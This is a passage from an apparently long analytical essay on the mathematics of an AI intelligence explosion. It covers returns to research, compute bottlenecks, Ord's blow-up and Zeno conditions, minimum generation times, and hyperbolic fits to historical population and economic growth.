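The model already represents diminishing returns with β, so their existence does not refute it. An explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Diminishing returns are a stronger objection to the assumption that β stays constant. In the worked example, β must stay constant through a millionfold gain and beyond, but the retraining study covered a gain of about 7,000-fold over eleven years, and nobody has data on how hard the next millionfold gain would be.

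Davidson and Houlden accept that returns will worsen, and assume that r falls steadily to zero at the limits of software efficiency, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If r started at 1.2, it would drop to 1 after one-sixth of that distance, when efficiency would have risen between 10-fold and about 500-fold. Progress would accelerate up to that point and then slow down. The steady decline is a guess, so the acceleration could end much earlier or much later.

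Eth and Davidson argue that the limits are probably well above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while training the largest AI models of early 2025 took close to 10^26. If human learning is that much more efficient, AI training has plenty of room to improve. But the brain estimate is very rough, and room for improvement does not guarantee that r would stay above 1 while researchers made use of it.

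### Compute for experiments

Automated AI researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to run, but the standard model includes only the compute that runs them. If the number of automated researchers grew a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same, each would have a thousandth as much for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

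Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth when compute for experiments is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for the fixed compute, and the condition is still that λ exceeds β.
- If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less. The condition is that λ multiplied by labour's share of research input exceeds β.
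- If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The ceiling can still be high. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour would only double research output.

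Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the wages, staff numbers and compute costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

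The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that each full-size experiment became more expensive. Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

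Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, in which σ is 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies and labour for the rest. At OpenAI, compute spending grew at a rate of about 1.3 per year and staff at 0.85, so the combined input grew at about 1.15. Efficiency growth of 1.1 then gives an r of just under 1, compared with 1.3 if staff were the only input. If compute stopped growing, only labour's third would count, which would reduce r to about 0.3. The same adjustment would reduce every central estimate in the table to less than 1.

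In the worked example, labour's share would have to exceed 80 per cent for growth to remain hyperbolic. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, lowered r by only a quarter to allow for fixed compute. If they had lowered it by two-thirds at that step, their estimate would have fallen below 1 at the next step.

Much of the disagreement is about whether useful experiments need less computing power as software improves. If better software multiplied the number of useful experiments and the number of researchers by the same factor, both inputs would grow together and the condition would again be that λ exceeds β, whatever the value of σ. Eth and Davidson think something like this is possible, because more efficient training lets the same computers run more experiments. They also expect automated researchers to design experiments more carefully, find bugs in advance and stop a run as soon as the result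 is clear.

However, the experiments that matter may have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Fixed hardware would then allow only a fixed number of them, no matter how efficient the software became. Eth and Davidson respond that small experiments can replace large ones, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for such predictions, but a one-time thousandfold reduction in experiment size does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, experiments would have to keep getting smaller relative to the largest models.

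The standard model, Jones's equation, also leaves out a limit on speed. It describes whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and it has no hard limit on how much work can happen in parallel. With enough automated researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, but in practice they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of historical data will add little, and propose experiments instead. Researchers could give teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much progress each makes, or check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. But a full test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few other organisations could afford.

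## Testing whether the loop blows up, accelerates or levels off

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, if A grows faster than exponentially, it becomes infinite at a finite date (a singularity). Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed a wider range of models and concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord of Oxford University shows that a singularity is harder to reach than the standard equation suggests. A loop can keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity, which also requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. The standard equation leaves out this requirement.

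### The blow-up condition

Ord replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) is the speed of progress when capability is A. At that speed, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A = A₀ to A = ∞

The model has a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. Otherwise, capability stays finite at every date. A singularity also requires f to be positive at every level above A₀, because growth would stop at any level where f fell to zero.

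The condition is easier to see in doubling times, which halve at each step if f(A) = A² and stay the same if f(A) = A. Their sum is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. The case f(A) = A log A lies between the two. Its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so the time per doubling shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These terms approach zero, but their sum has no upper limit, so growth accelerates forever without a singularity. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially.

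The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) had already explored this borderline in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He solved a version with f(A) = A(1 + log A) and found no singularity, but squaring the factor in brackets produced one. In every column of the table, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year.

| Years | f = A | f = A(1 + log A) | f = A(1 + log A)² | f = A² |
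|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.72 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 8,100 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | no value | no value |
| 3 | 20.1 | 190 million | no value | no value |

A log A growth could occur if A is the number of automated researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the form plausible but easy to disrupt. For instance, if harder problems also divided the speed of progress by A^0.1, growth would eventually become slower than exponential. If continuous equations described growth completely, acceleration without a singularity would be little more than a curiosity.

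### Why generation time matters

In a continuous equation, every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. This works well for a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because sound travels 30 metres in about a tenth of a second. It works less well for AI, since a new model can't help with research until someone has trained it. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of steps and calls the length of each step the generation time.

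Suppose each cycle takes a year and raises capability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, but the stepwise version never does, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. This would remain true with larger finite gains per cycle, or with shorter cycles as long as their length stayed above some fixed minimum.

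Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. A loop made of discrete steps has a singularity if and only if both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to an infinite total.

Both conditions are necessary, since capability can't become infinite in a finite number of cycles, or if the gains have a finite sum. Together they are sufficient, because infinitely many cycles then happen before a fixed date and raise capability past every level. Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.

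A loop must meet both conditions to have a singularity, however easily it meets one of them. In one of Ord's examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n of the first cycle's length and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. If the first cycle takes a year and A starts at 1, capability reaches 2,048 after 22 months and a number with 620 digits after 25 months. This loop has no singularity, because the cycle lengths add up to infinity. In another example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. That loop has a singularity about a century after it starts, but its first million cycles take 13.5 years and add only about 14 to capability. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous its growth would be.

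The theorem also means that shrinking doubling times do not prove that a singularity is coming. In the loop that adds A² every year, the average doubling time is 4.3 months in the third year, 2.2 months in the fourth and 1.1 months in the fifth. It roughly halves each year, as in the standard examples of a singularity, but only because more doublings fit into each cycle, which still lasts a year.

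### Solomonoff's model, with and without a floor

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled a loop in which each cycle takes less time than the last. He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years and that artificial ones would speed this up in proportion to their number. Cheaper computing would buy more artificial scientists for the same money.

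In Solomonoff's model, the timing of the singularity depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy an artificial workforce as large as the human one at the starting price, the model becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting spending by 99 per cent makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not expect infinity, and wrote that such results usually show the equations breaking down. He identified the weak point as the assumption that costs would keep falling exponentially. He thought the scientific workforce would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

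In Ord's simpler version, described earlier, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last (24 months, then 12, 6, 3 and so on), which leads to a singularity at month 48. The table compares this with the same loop when no doubling can take less than three months.

| Month | Computing speed without a floor | Computing speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
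| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 |
| 60 | no value | 512 |

At month 48, the loop with a three-month floor has reached 32 times its starting speed. Halving the floor to six weeks would add only one more doubling by then, bringing it to 64 times. Even with the three-month floor, computing speed still multiplies by 16 every year, compared with about 1.4 at the start.

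The two columns are identical until month 45, three months before the predicted singularity, so nobody could tell the loops apart by measuring speed up to that point. An engineer who knew how quickly a factory can produce a new generation of chips might be able to tell them apart.

### What could slow the loop first

Ord thinks a particularly likely limit on the loop is a minimum generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. A round could take seconds for an edit to the scaffolding around a model, months for better pretraining, or decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffolding may improve for a while, but Ord expects it to stall if the underlying model stays the same.

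The research group Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the loop. Its paper *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Under median assumptions, software must double five times for the pace of progress to double, or six times if training runs are also shortened. In a separate simulation that begins with 100-day training runs, retraining delays the singularity from about five months to 16.

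Both of Forethought's calculations assume that training times can keep shrinking. Halving 100 days ten times leaves 2.3 hours, and halving it ten more times leaves eight seconds. Training runs this short would require spreading the work over ever more chips at once, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow the loop much more if that is impossible. There is a strong case that retraining need not prevent the early acceleration, but little reason here to expect the acceleration to continue without limit.

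Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two feedback loops besides software, one from better chip designs and one from producing more chips. These loops matter most if software stops improving while computing power is fixed. But they involve physical manufacturing, so each round of improvement is probably much harder to shorten than in software. A software loop that stalled for lack of compute might therefore resume later at a slower pace.

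**Data.** Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two ways training data could hold back AI that does its own research. Companies can now improve their data by copying the skills of human experts, but an AI better than those experts would have to produce superior examples itself. Also, today's models learned their techniques from millions of documents, such as tutorials, discussions and human code, which don't exist for techniques that AI invents.

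Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so each step could still be shorter than the last. The theorem supports this reasoning. If every doubling in the Solomonoff example took 50 per cent longer, the singularity would move from month 48 to month 72. But the conclusion depends on the slowdown factor staying constant. If it doubled at each step, every doubling would take 24 months and growth would be only exponential. Forethought argues that the factor would be constant but does not measure it.

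**Algorithms.** Forethought accepts that if training compute stopped growing, progress might be half as fast and the return to research, r, half as large, because some improvements to algorithms help only in larger training runs. It says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving r would bring every central estimate in the previous section's table below 1, although Davidson and Houlden's estimate already accounts for part of the effect.

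Even perfect use of current technology might leave AI far below what physics permits. Ord distinguishes the best possible neural network from the best possible algorithm, and the best possible silicon chip from the best possible computer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software could raise effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Better chip technology could add about six more, and greater chip production about five. These numbers are very uncertain. Davidson, discussing his work with Houlden, called the estimates of the limits especially speculative and said he had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's.

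The need for larger training runs looks like the most immediate obstacle to a software loop, because it could keep the loop from accelerating at all. A minimum generation time would start to matter once the loop was accelerating. If the estimates of physical limits are even roughly right, those limits would stop the loop only after enormous gains.

### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord combines two of these limits, a minimum generation time and a maximum level of capability, into a possible sequence of phases:

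- Phase 0: People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI does more and more of the research and shortens the generation time. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: AI does all the research, and the generation time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- Phase 3: Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

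In this sequence, the acceleration of phase 1 fades before anything runs out. As the generation time nears its floor, the growth rate still rises, but by less each year. An equation fitted to the middle of phase 1 would predict a singularity that does not occur. The Solomonoff loop with a floor goes through the same change at month 45.

The return to exponential growth also depends on Ord's assumption that every cycle multiplies capability by the same factor. If every cycle added the same amount instead, capability would rise in a straight line once the generation time stopped falling. If each cycle multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, growth would remain super-exponential even with a fixed generation time. The phases are a plausible scenario, but nobody yet has data on a complete run through them.

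A ceiling is hard to detect until capability is close to it. In the simplest model, logistic growth, capability A grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − A/K), where k is the initial rate and K is the ceiling. When capability is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent. The rate halves when capability reaches half the ceiling, and at the original rate capability would then reach the ceiling in one more doubling time.

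Even if the loop levels off without a singularity, it could first produce a lot of progress. Davidson and Houlden simulated a software loop with limits, drawing the inputs from ranges they judged plausible. In about 60 per cent of runs, the loop compressed at least three years of AI progress into one year or less. In about 20 per cent, it compressed at least ten years into that time. These percentages depend on the same speculative limits. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

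### Can resource limits rule out a blow-up?

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) offers a method that would let companies and regulators certify that a blow-up will not happen. The method uses records of electrical power, data-transfer speeds, dataset sizes and benchmark results.

The method has two parts. One estimates the growth exponent p by adding the contribution of better algorithms to those of compute, data and energy. A total above 1 indicates that a blow-up is possible if no physical limit gets in the way. The other part sets an upper limit on the speed of progress:

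dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

Here I is capability, and φ(t) is the rate at which the hardware can process information, limited by power, memory or data transfer. Φ(I) describes how much faster a more capable system improves with the same hardware. If φ is bounded and the integral of 1/Φ is infinite, I cannot blow up. This is Ord's blow-up condition applied to the upper bound.

The mathematics of this upper limit is sound, but a cap on power rules out a singularity only if Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I. If Φ(I) = I², a constant φ still gives a singularity. This could happen in a software explosion, where AI learns to make better use of fixed hardware. An electricity meter measures φ, but it gives no information about Φ at capability levels that no system has reached.

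The framework's thermodynamic limit is also very loose, and practical hardware will reach other limits long before it. The limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt facility operating at that minimum could erase about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, the facility could repeat one of the largest training runs of early 2025 about three times a second.

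Jafari and colleagues also derive their continuous model by letting the time between updates shrink to zero, and they prove that this model blows up when p is above 1. By Ord's theorem, that result need not hold if updates still take weeks or months. So the framework can give a false alarm, as well as false assurance when Φ is wrong.

Another problem is that the proposed capability scale cannot show a blow-up. It measures how close a model's errors are to the lowest achievable level on each benchmark, so a model that reached the lowest possible error on every task would have a finite score. The scale also sets the starting capability to zero, which changes the estimate of p. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially has an exponent of 1. If we subtract 1 so that it starts at zero, the exponent measured when the original quantity has doubled is only 0.5. This contradicts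 Jafari and colleagues' claim that such shifts do not affect their tests.

One of their case studies contains an error. They consider investment that becomes infinite at a finite date and conclude that capability remains finite if p is 1 or less. But under their own equations, the effect of that investment adds up to infinity by the same date, so capability becomes infinite too. An assessor who relied on the case study would underestimate the risk from self-reinforcing investment.

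The statistical rule is weaker still. Jafari and colleagues treat p as safely at or below 1 if a test fails to show that it is above 1 and the resource limit also holds. With few or noisy measurements, the test would usually miss a p that really was above 1. By their own formula, if measurements of the speed of progress have errors of about 30 per cent and capability varies by a typical factor of 2.7 around its average, an analyst would need about 56 independent measurements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a p of 1.1 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a p of 1.05, close to Davidson and Houlden's median, would require more than 220 measurements, which would take over 18 years at one a month.

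Records of power and bandwidth can still help show which resources are limiting progress. They can't establish safety unless there is also good reason to believe that Φ will stay within bounds.

### Why measurements over a finite range cannot settle the question

More data would not fully solve the problem. The blow-up condition concerns f at every level of capability up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity.

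In the previous section's worked example, the loop with p = 1.1 reaches a millionfold gain after 7.5 years. If harder problems then lower p to 0.9, it never blows up. The loop with p = 0.9 takes 29.8 years to reach the same level, but if a better method then raises p to 1.5, it blows up about eight years later. An analyst extrapolating from perfect data on the first millionfold gain would predict the wrong outcome in both cases.

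The mathematics allows such reversals because faster growth at one level can make up for slower growth at another. A steadily rising growth rate also does not prove that a singularity will occur. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 30 per cent. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Someone who assumed the standard equation would instead infer a singularity from the same figures.

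A true singularity can also look exponential for a long time. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models people working on computers at a steady pace while the computers contribute more and more. If people alone would double computing speed every two years, the model's growth rate is only 5 per cent above that pace 8.7 years before the singularity, and 58 per cent above it 2.9 years before.

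Measured returns are still useful evidence. Ord thinks an exponent above 1 over some range should raise the estimated chance of an explosion, and one below 1 should lower it. He also recommends checking whether the exponent is rising or falling. Near the threshold, though, a difference too small for today's rough measurements to detect can determine the outcome.

For a practical decision, whether growth becomes infinite matters less than what happens over the next few factors of ten. A forecast that capability will rise a hundredfold in a year depends on the equation holding only over that range, but that range lies beyond the existing data.

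Generation time may offer better evidence than the growth curve because engineers can study what sets it. They can examine how long the largest training runs take, which experiments must finish before the next can begin, and how much faster each stage could become. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If the reported times fell quickly, acceleration could continue. If they stopped falling while each cycle still improved capability by the same percentage, growth would settle into an exponential, even if capability was still rising very fast.

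## Reading a finite-time singularity as a sign of regime change

A fitted blow-up date can be useful even when nothing will become infinite, because the growth law must fail before then. The date is therefore an upper limit on when a regime change, a switch to different dynamics, will occur. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, regard singularities as idealisations that never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

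Exponential growth can't last forever either, but its deadline is usually much later and depends on the maximum possible size. The world had three billion people in 1960. Growing at a constant 2 per cent a year, the population would have taken about 540 years to fill the land with one person per square metre. A hyperbolic formula published that year gave a deadline only 66 years away.

World population is a good test of the regime-change reading because that deadline has now passed.

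### The doomsday formula

According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were the first to show how well a hyperbola fits the history of world population. They collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958.

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and their best fit was

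N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

where N is the population and τ (tau) is the number of years left until late 2026. The growth exponent p is about 2.01, so the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. At any date, the population takes about half the remaining time to double. The typical error of the fit was 7 per cent. The formula becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the researchers called that date doomsday. They joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be squeezed to death.

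The table compares the formula with the dates at which the population passed each round number.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 3.7% |
| 2022 | 8 | 45 | 25% |

On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over eight billion people. Population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the 1960s, or in 1970 according to the data Johansen and Sornette used. It fell to about 1 per cent by 2019 and has fallen slightly further since. The fact-checking site Faktoje (2024) attributes the slowdown mainly to lower birth rates. Roodman cites United Nations figures in which births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

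Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended almost exactly this change, a halving of the birth rate to just over two children per family. They thought governments would need some control mechanism, such as heavy taxes on large families, but most of the world reached that level without one.

The break was hard to see in the population totals. The formula's growth rate passed 2.1 per cent, the highest rate ever recorded, in about 1980. Actual growth was already slowing by then, but the population was still larger than the formula predicted because it had grown faster than expected in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that the population was still ahead in 1994. An analyst who compared only the totals would have noticed the regime change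 about 30 years late, much later than one who tracked the growth rate.

The deadline was also very loose. By the formula, the land would not have reached one person per square metre until about eleven hours before doomsday. A limit on the speed of growth gives a much earlier deadline. Even in the fastest-growing countries, births have rarely exceeded deaths by more than about 4 per cent of the population a year. The formula reaches that rate in 2002, so a demographer in 1960 could have known that it would fail by then, at least 24 years before its singularity. Similarly, a minimum generation time would make an AI growth law fail earlier than a limit on capability would.

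### Why population growth accelerated

The 1960 formula gives little detail about what links population to its own growth rate. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. As Johansen and Sornette set it out, his model has three parts:

1. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them.
2. Output depends on technology and labour, with diminishing returns to labour because land is limited.
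3. Extra output supports more people and does not make anyone richer, so income per person stays at subsistence level.

Better technology then raises the population that the land can feed, and the larger population improves technology faster. Combining the three parts gives

dL/dt = cL²

where L is the population and c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost the same exponent as in the 1960 formula.

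Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimate of p was 2.22 for the data up to 1960. The model can also be tested without fitting a curve to time, because it implies that technology should have advanced fastest in the regions with the most people when oceans separated the peoples of the world. Johansen and Sornette note that this matches history, with Eurasia and Africa ahead of the Americas, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. Four regions are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways, but this evidence does not rely on guesses about how fast the ancient population grew.

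A mechanism helps to explain why the acceleration ended as well as why it happened. The third part of Kremer's model stopped holding when families in richer societies began having fewer children. Roodman cites one explanation from the economist Oded Galor: better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and invest more in each. If this is right, the technology that had driven the acceleration also ended it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the fall in fertility can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income in rich countries over the past 150 years. On this account, AI that could do human work would restore the link between output and the number of workers.

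Johansen and Sornette also show that several quantities can explode together when none would do so alone. In one of their examples the population is constant, and technology A and capital K (such as machines and buildings) help each other to grow:

dA/dt = bA^θ K^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α) K^α

If capital were fixed, technology would blow up only if θ exceeded 1. When capital grows too, technology blows up if θ + β exceeds 1. If θ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology, by itself, lowers its percentage growth rate, but growth in capital more than offsets this, and both become infinite on the same date. An analyst who measured returns to technology while holding capital constant would wrongly conclude that no singularity would occur.

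### Later fits and their dates

Johansen and Sornette fitted United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998. A plain hyperbola gave a blow-up date of 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, a pattern that Sornette's group also looks for in financial bubbles. This improved the fit considerably and gave 2056, although a second solution, almost as good, gave 2079. They repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out or adding a few points at either end, and all but the version that ended in 1970 gave dates of 2052 ± 10 years.

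The ten-year margin is too narrow. It accounts for small changes to the data but not for the choice of equation, and the singularity date from Johansen and Sornette's plain hyperbola falls well outside it. The equation with oscillations has seven adjustable parameters, which is a lot for a short series of population estimates.

They consider it remarkable that economic data point to nearly the same date. Their best fit to the Dow Jones share index, from 1790 to 2000, gave 2053. But they discarded most of the fits to the index because some of the values looked unreasonable, and they fitted the logarithm of share prices, whereas for population they fitted the number of people. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if both fits had used the same equation. The share-price fit also forecast that the Dow Jones would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000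 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, so growth had already fallen behind the fitted curve.

Roodman fitted gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The equation in simplified form is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world product, s and B set the strength of the feedback, and δ (delta) is a constant that covers losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge. The growth exponent p is 1 + B. Because shocks accumulate, the model produces a range of possible histories. An epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years, and everything that depends on the invention comes later too. Roodman's preferred estimate of B was 0.55, and half of the simulated futures blew up by 2047.

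| Fit | Data | p | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, year 0 to 1958 | 2.01 | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain hyperbola | Population, year 0 to 1998 | 1.5 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, year 0 to 1998 | 1.7 | 2056 |
| Roodman | World product, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 1.55 | 2047 (median) |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BC to 2019 | about 1.5 | 2175 (median) |

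The four population fits use much the same history, yet their singularity dates differ by up to 149 years. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the 1960 formula, reports a reasonably good fit with a date of around 2100. A hyperbola rises so steeply near its singularity that a modest slowdown in the latest data moves the fitted date by decades.

Roodman's model put the chance that the economy would never blow up at about one in 10^69. This number assumes the model is correct, and there is good evidence that it isn't. Since 1960, world product has fallen steadily further behind the model's predictions. With B at 0.55 and 28 years left before the singularity, the model implies that the economy should have been growing by roughly 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4 per cent a year.

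The blow-up date has also moved. Roodman's median estimate was 2031 using only the data up to 2000, and 2047 after adding the next 19 years of data, so the singularity was almost as far away in 2019 as in 2000. If a growth law is correct, its blow-up date should stay roughly the same as new data arrive. A date that keeps receding suggests that the law has already stopped holding. When Roodman used an alternative series for world product up to 2000, the median was 2022, which has passed.

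The same equation fails badly on income per person, which barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly. In the median simulation fitted to that series, income becomes infinite by 6600 BC.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history differently. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world product since two million BC as a combination of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Each has a constant growth rate, and the economy speeds up when a faster one becomes large enough to matter. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives the doubling times from Hanson's work as about 900 years after farming began and about 15 years since the Second World War.

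A hyperbola fitted to past growth implies a date for the singularity. In Hanson's model, however, growth between jumps is exponential, so a curve fitted to such a period can't be used to predict the next jump. The only evidence about that jump is the pattern of earlier ones, and there have been just two.

If the next jump were as large as the one from farming to the post-war economy, a factor of 60, the world economy would double every three months. Roodman reports that Hanson himself projected a doubling time measured in days. In this kind of model, the new mode is already growing long before anyone notices it. Suppose one-millionth of today's economy doubled every three months. It would take more than three years to reach 1 per cent of the size of the rest, but less than two more years to equal it. Anyone tracking the right small sector would therefore have years of warning, far more than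 statistics for the whole economy would give.

However, a long sequence of ever faster exponentials looks much like a hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette mention that Hanson also plotted world product against the time remaining until 2050. He got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give, with ripples at the transitions between exponentials. Roodman adds that if the jumps kept coming closer together, the sequence would itself end in a singularity.

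Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questioned whether the ancient data are good enough to support the hyperbola. If they aren't, the apparent acceleration could come mainly from a single jump, the Industrial Revolution. Roodman notes that one widely used database gives its population estimates an uncertainty of 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. Johansen and Sornette put the population at about 300 million 2,000 years ago and 600 million some 1,600 years later, or average growth of 0.04 per cent a year. If the first figure could be off by 75 per cent, average growth could have been anywhere from less than 0.01 to 0.13 per cent, a range too wide to tell whether growth was speeding up over those centuries.

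The estimates are not independent either. Historians have often copied or adjusted one another's figures, and Johansen and Sornette say that all population statistics for past centuries come from statistical models. A smooth curve through the data may therefore partly reflect the smooth curves that earlier researchers used to fill gaps. Estimates of world product are even less certain. For dates before 1500 without an income estimate, Roodman assumed that income per person had risen with population, so the early part of the series is derived largely from the population series.

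Roodman tested how errors in the data would affect the median date. Lowering all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty moved it only from 2047 to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. But these tests shift every ancient figure in the same direction, so they don't cover errors that vary from century to century. Those errors matter most for deciding between a steady rise and a few jumps.

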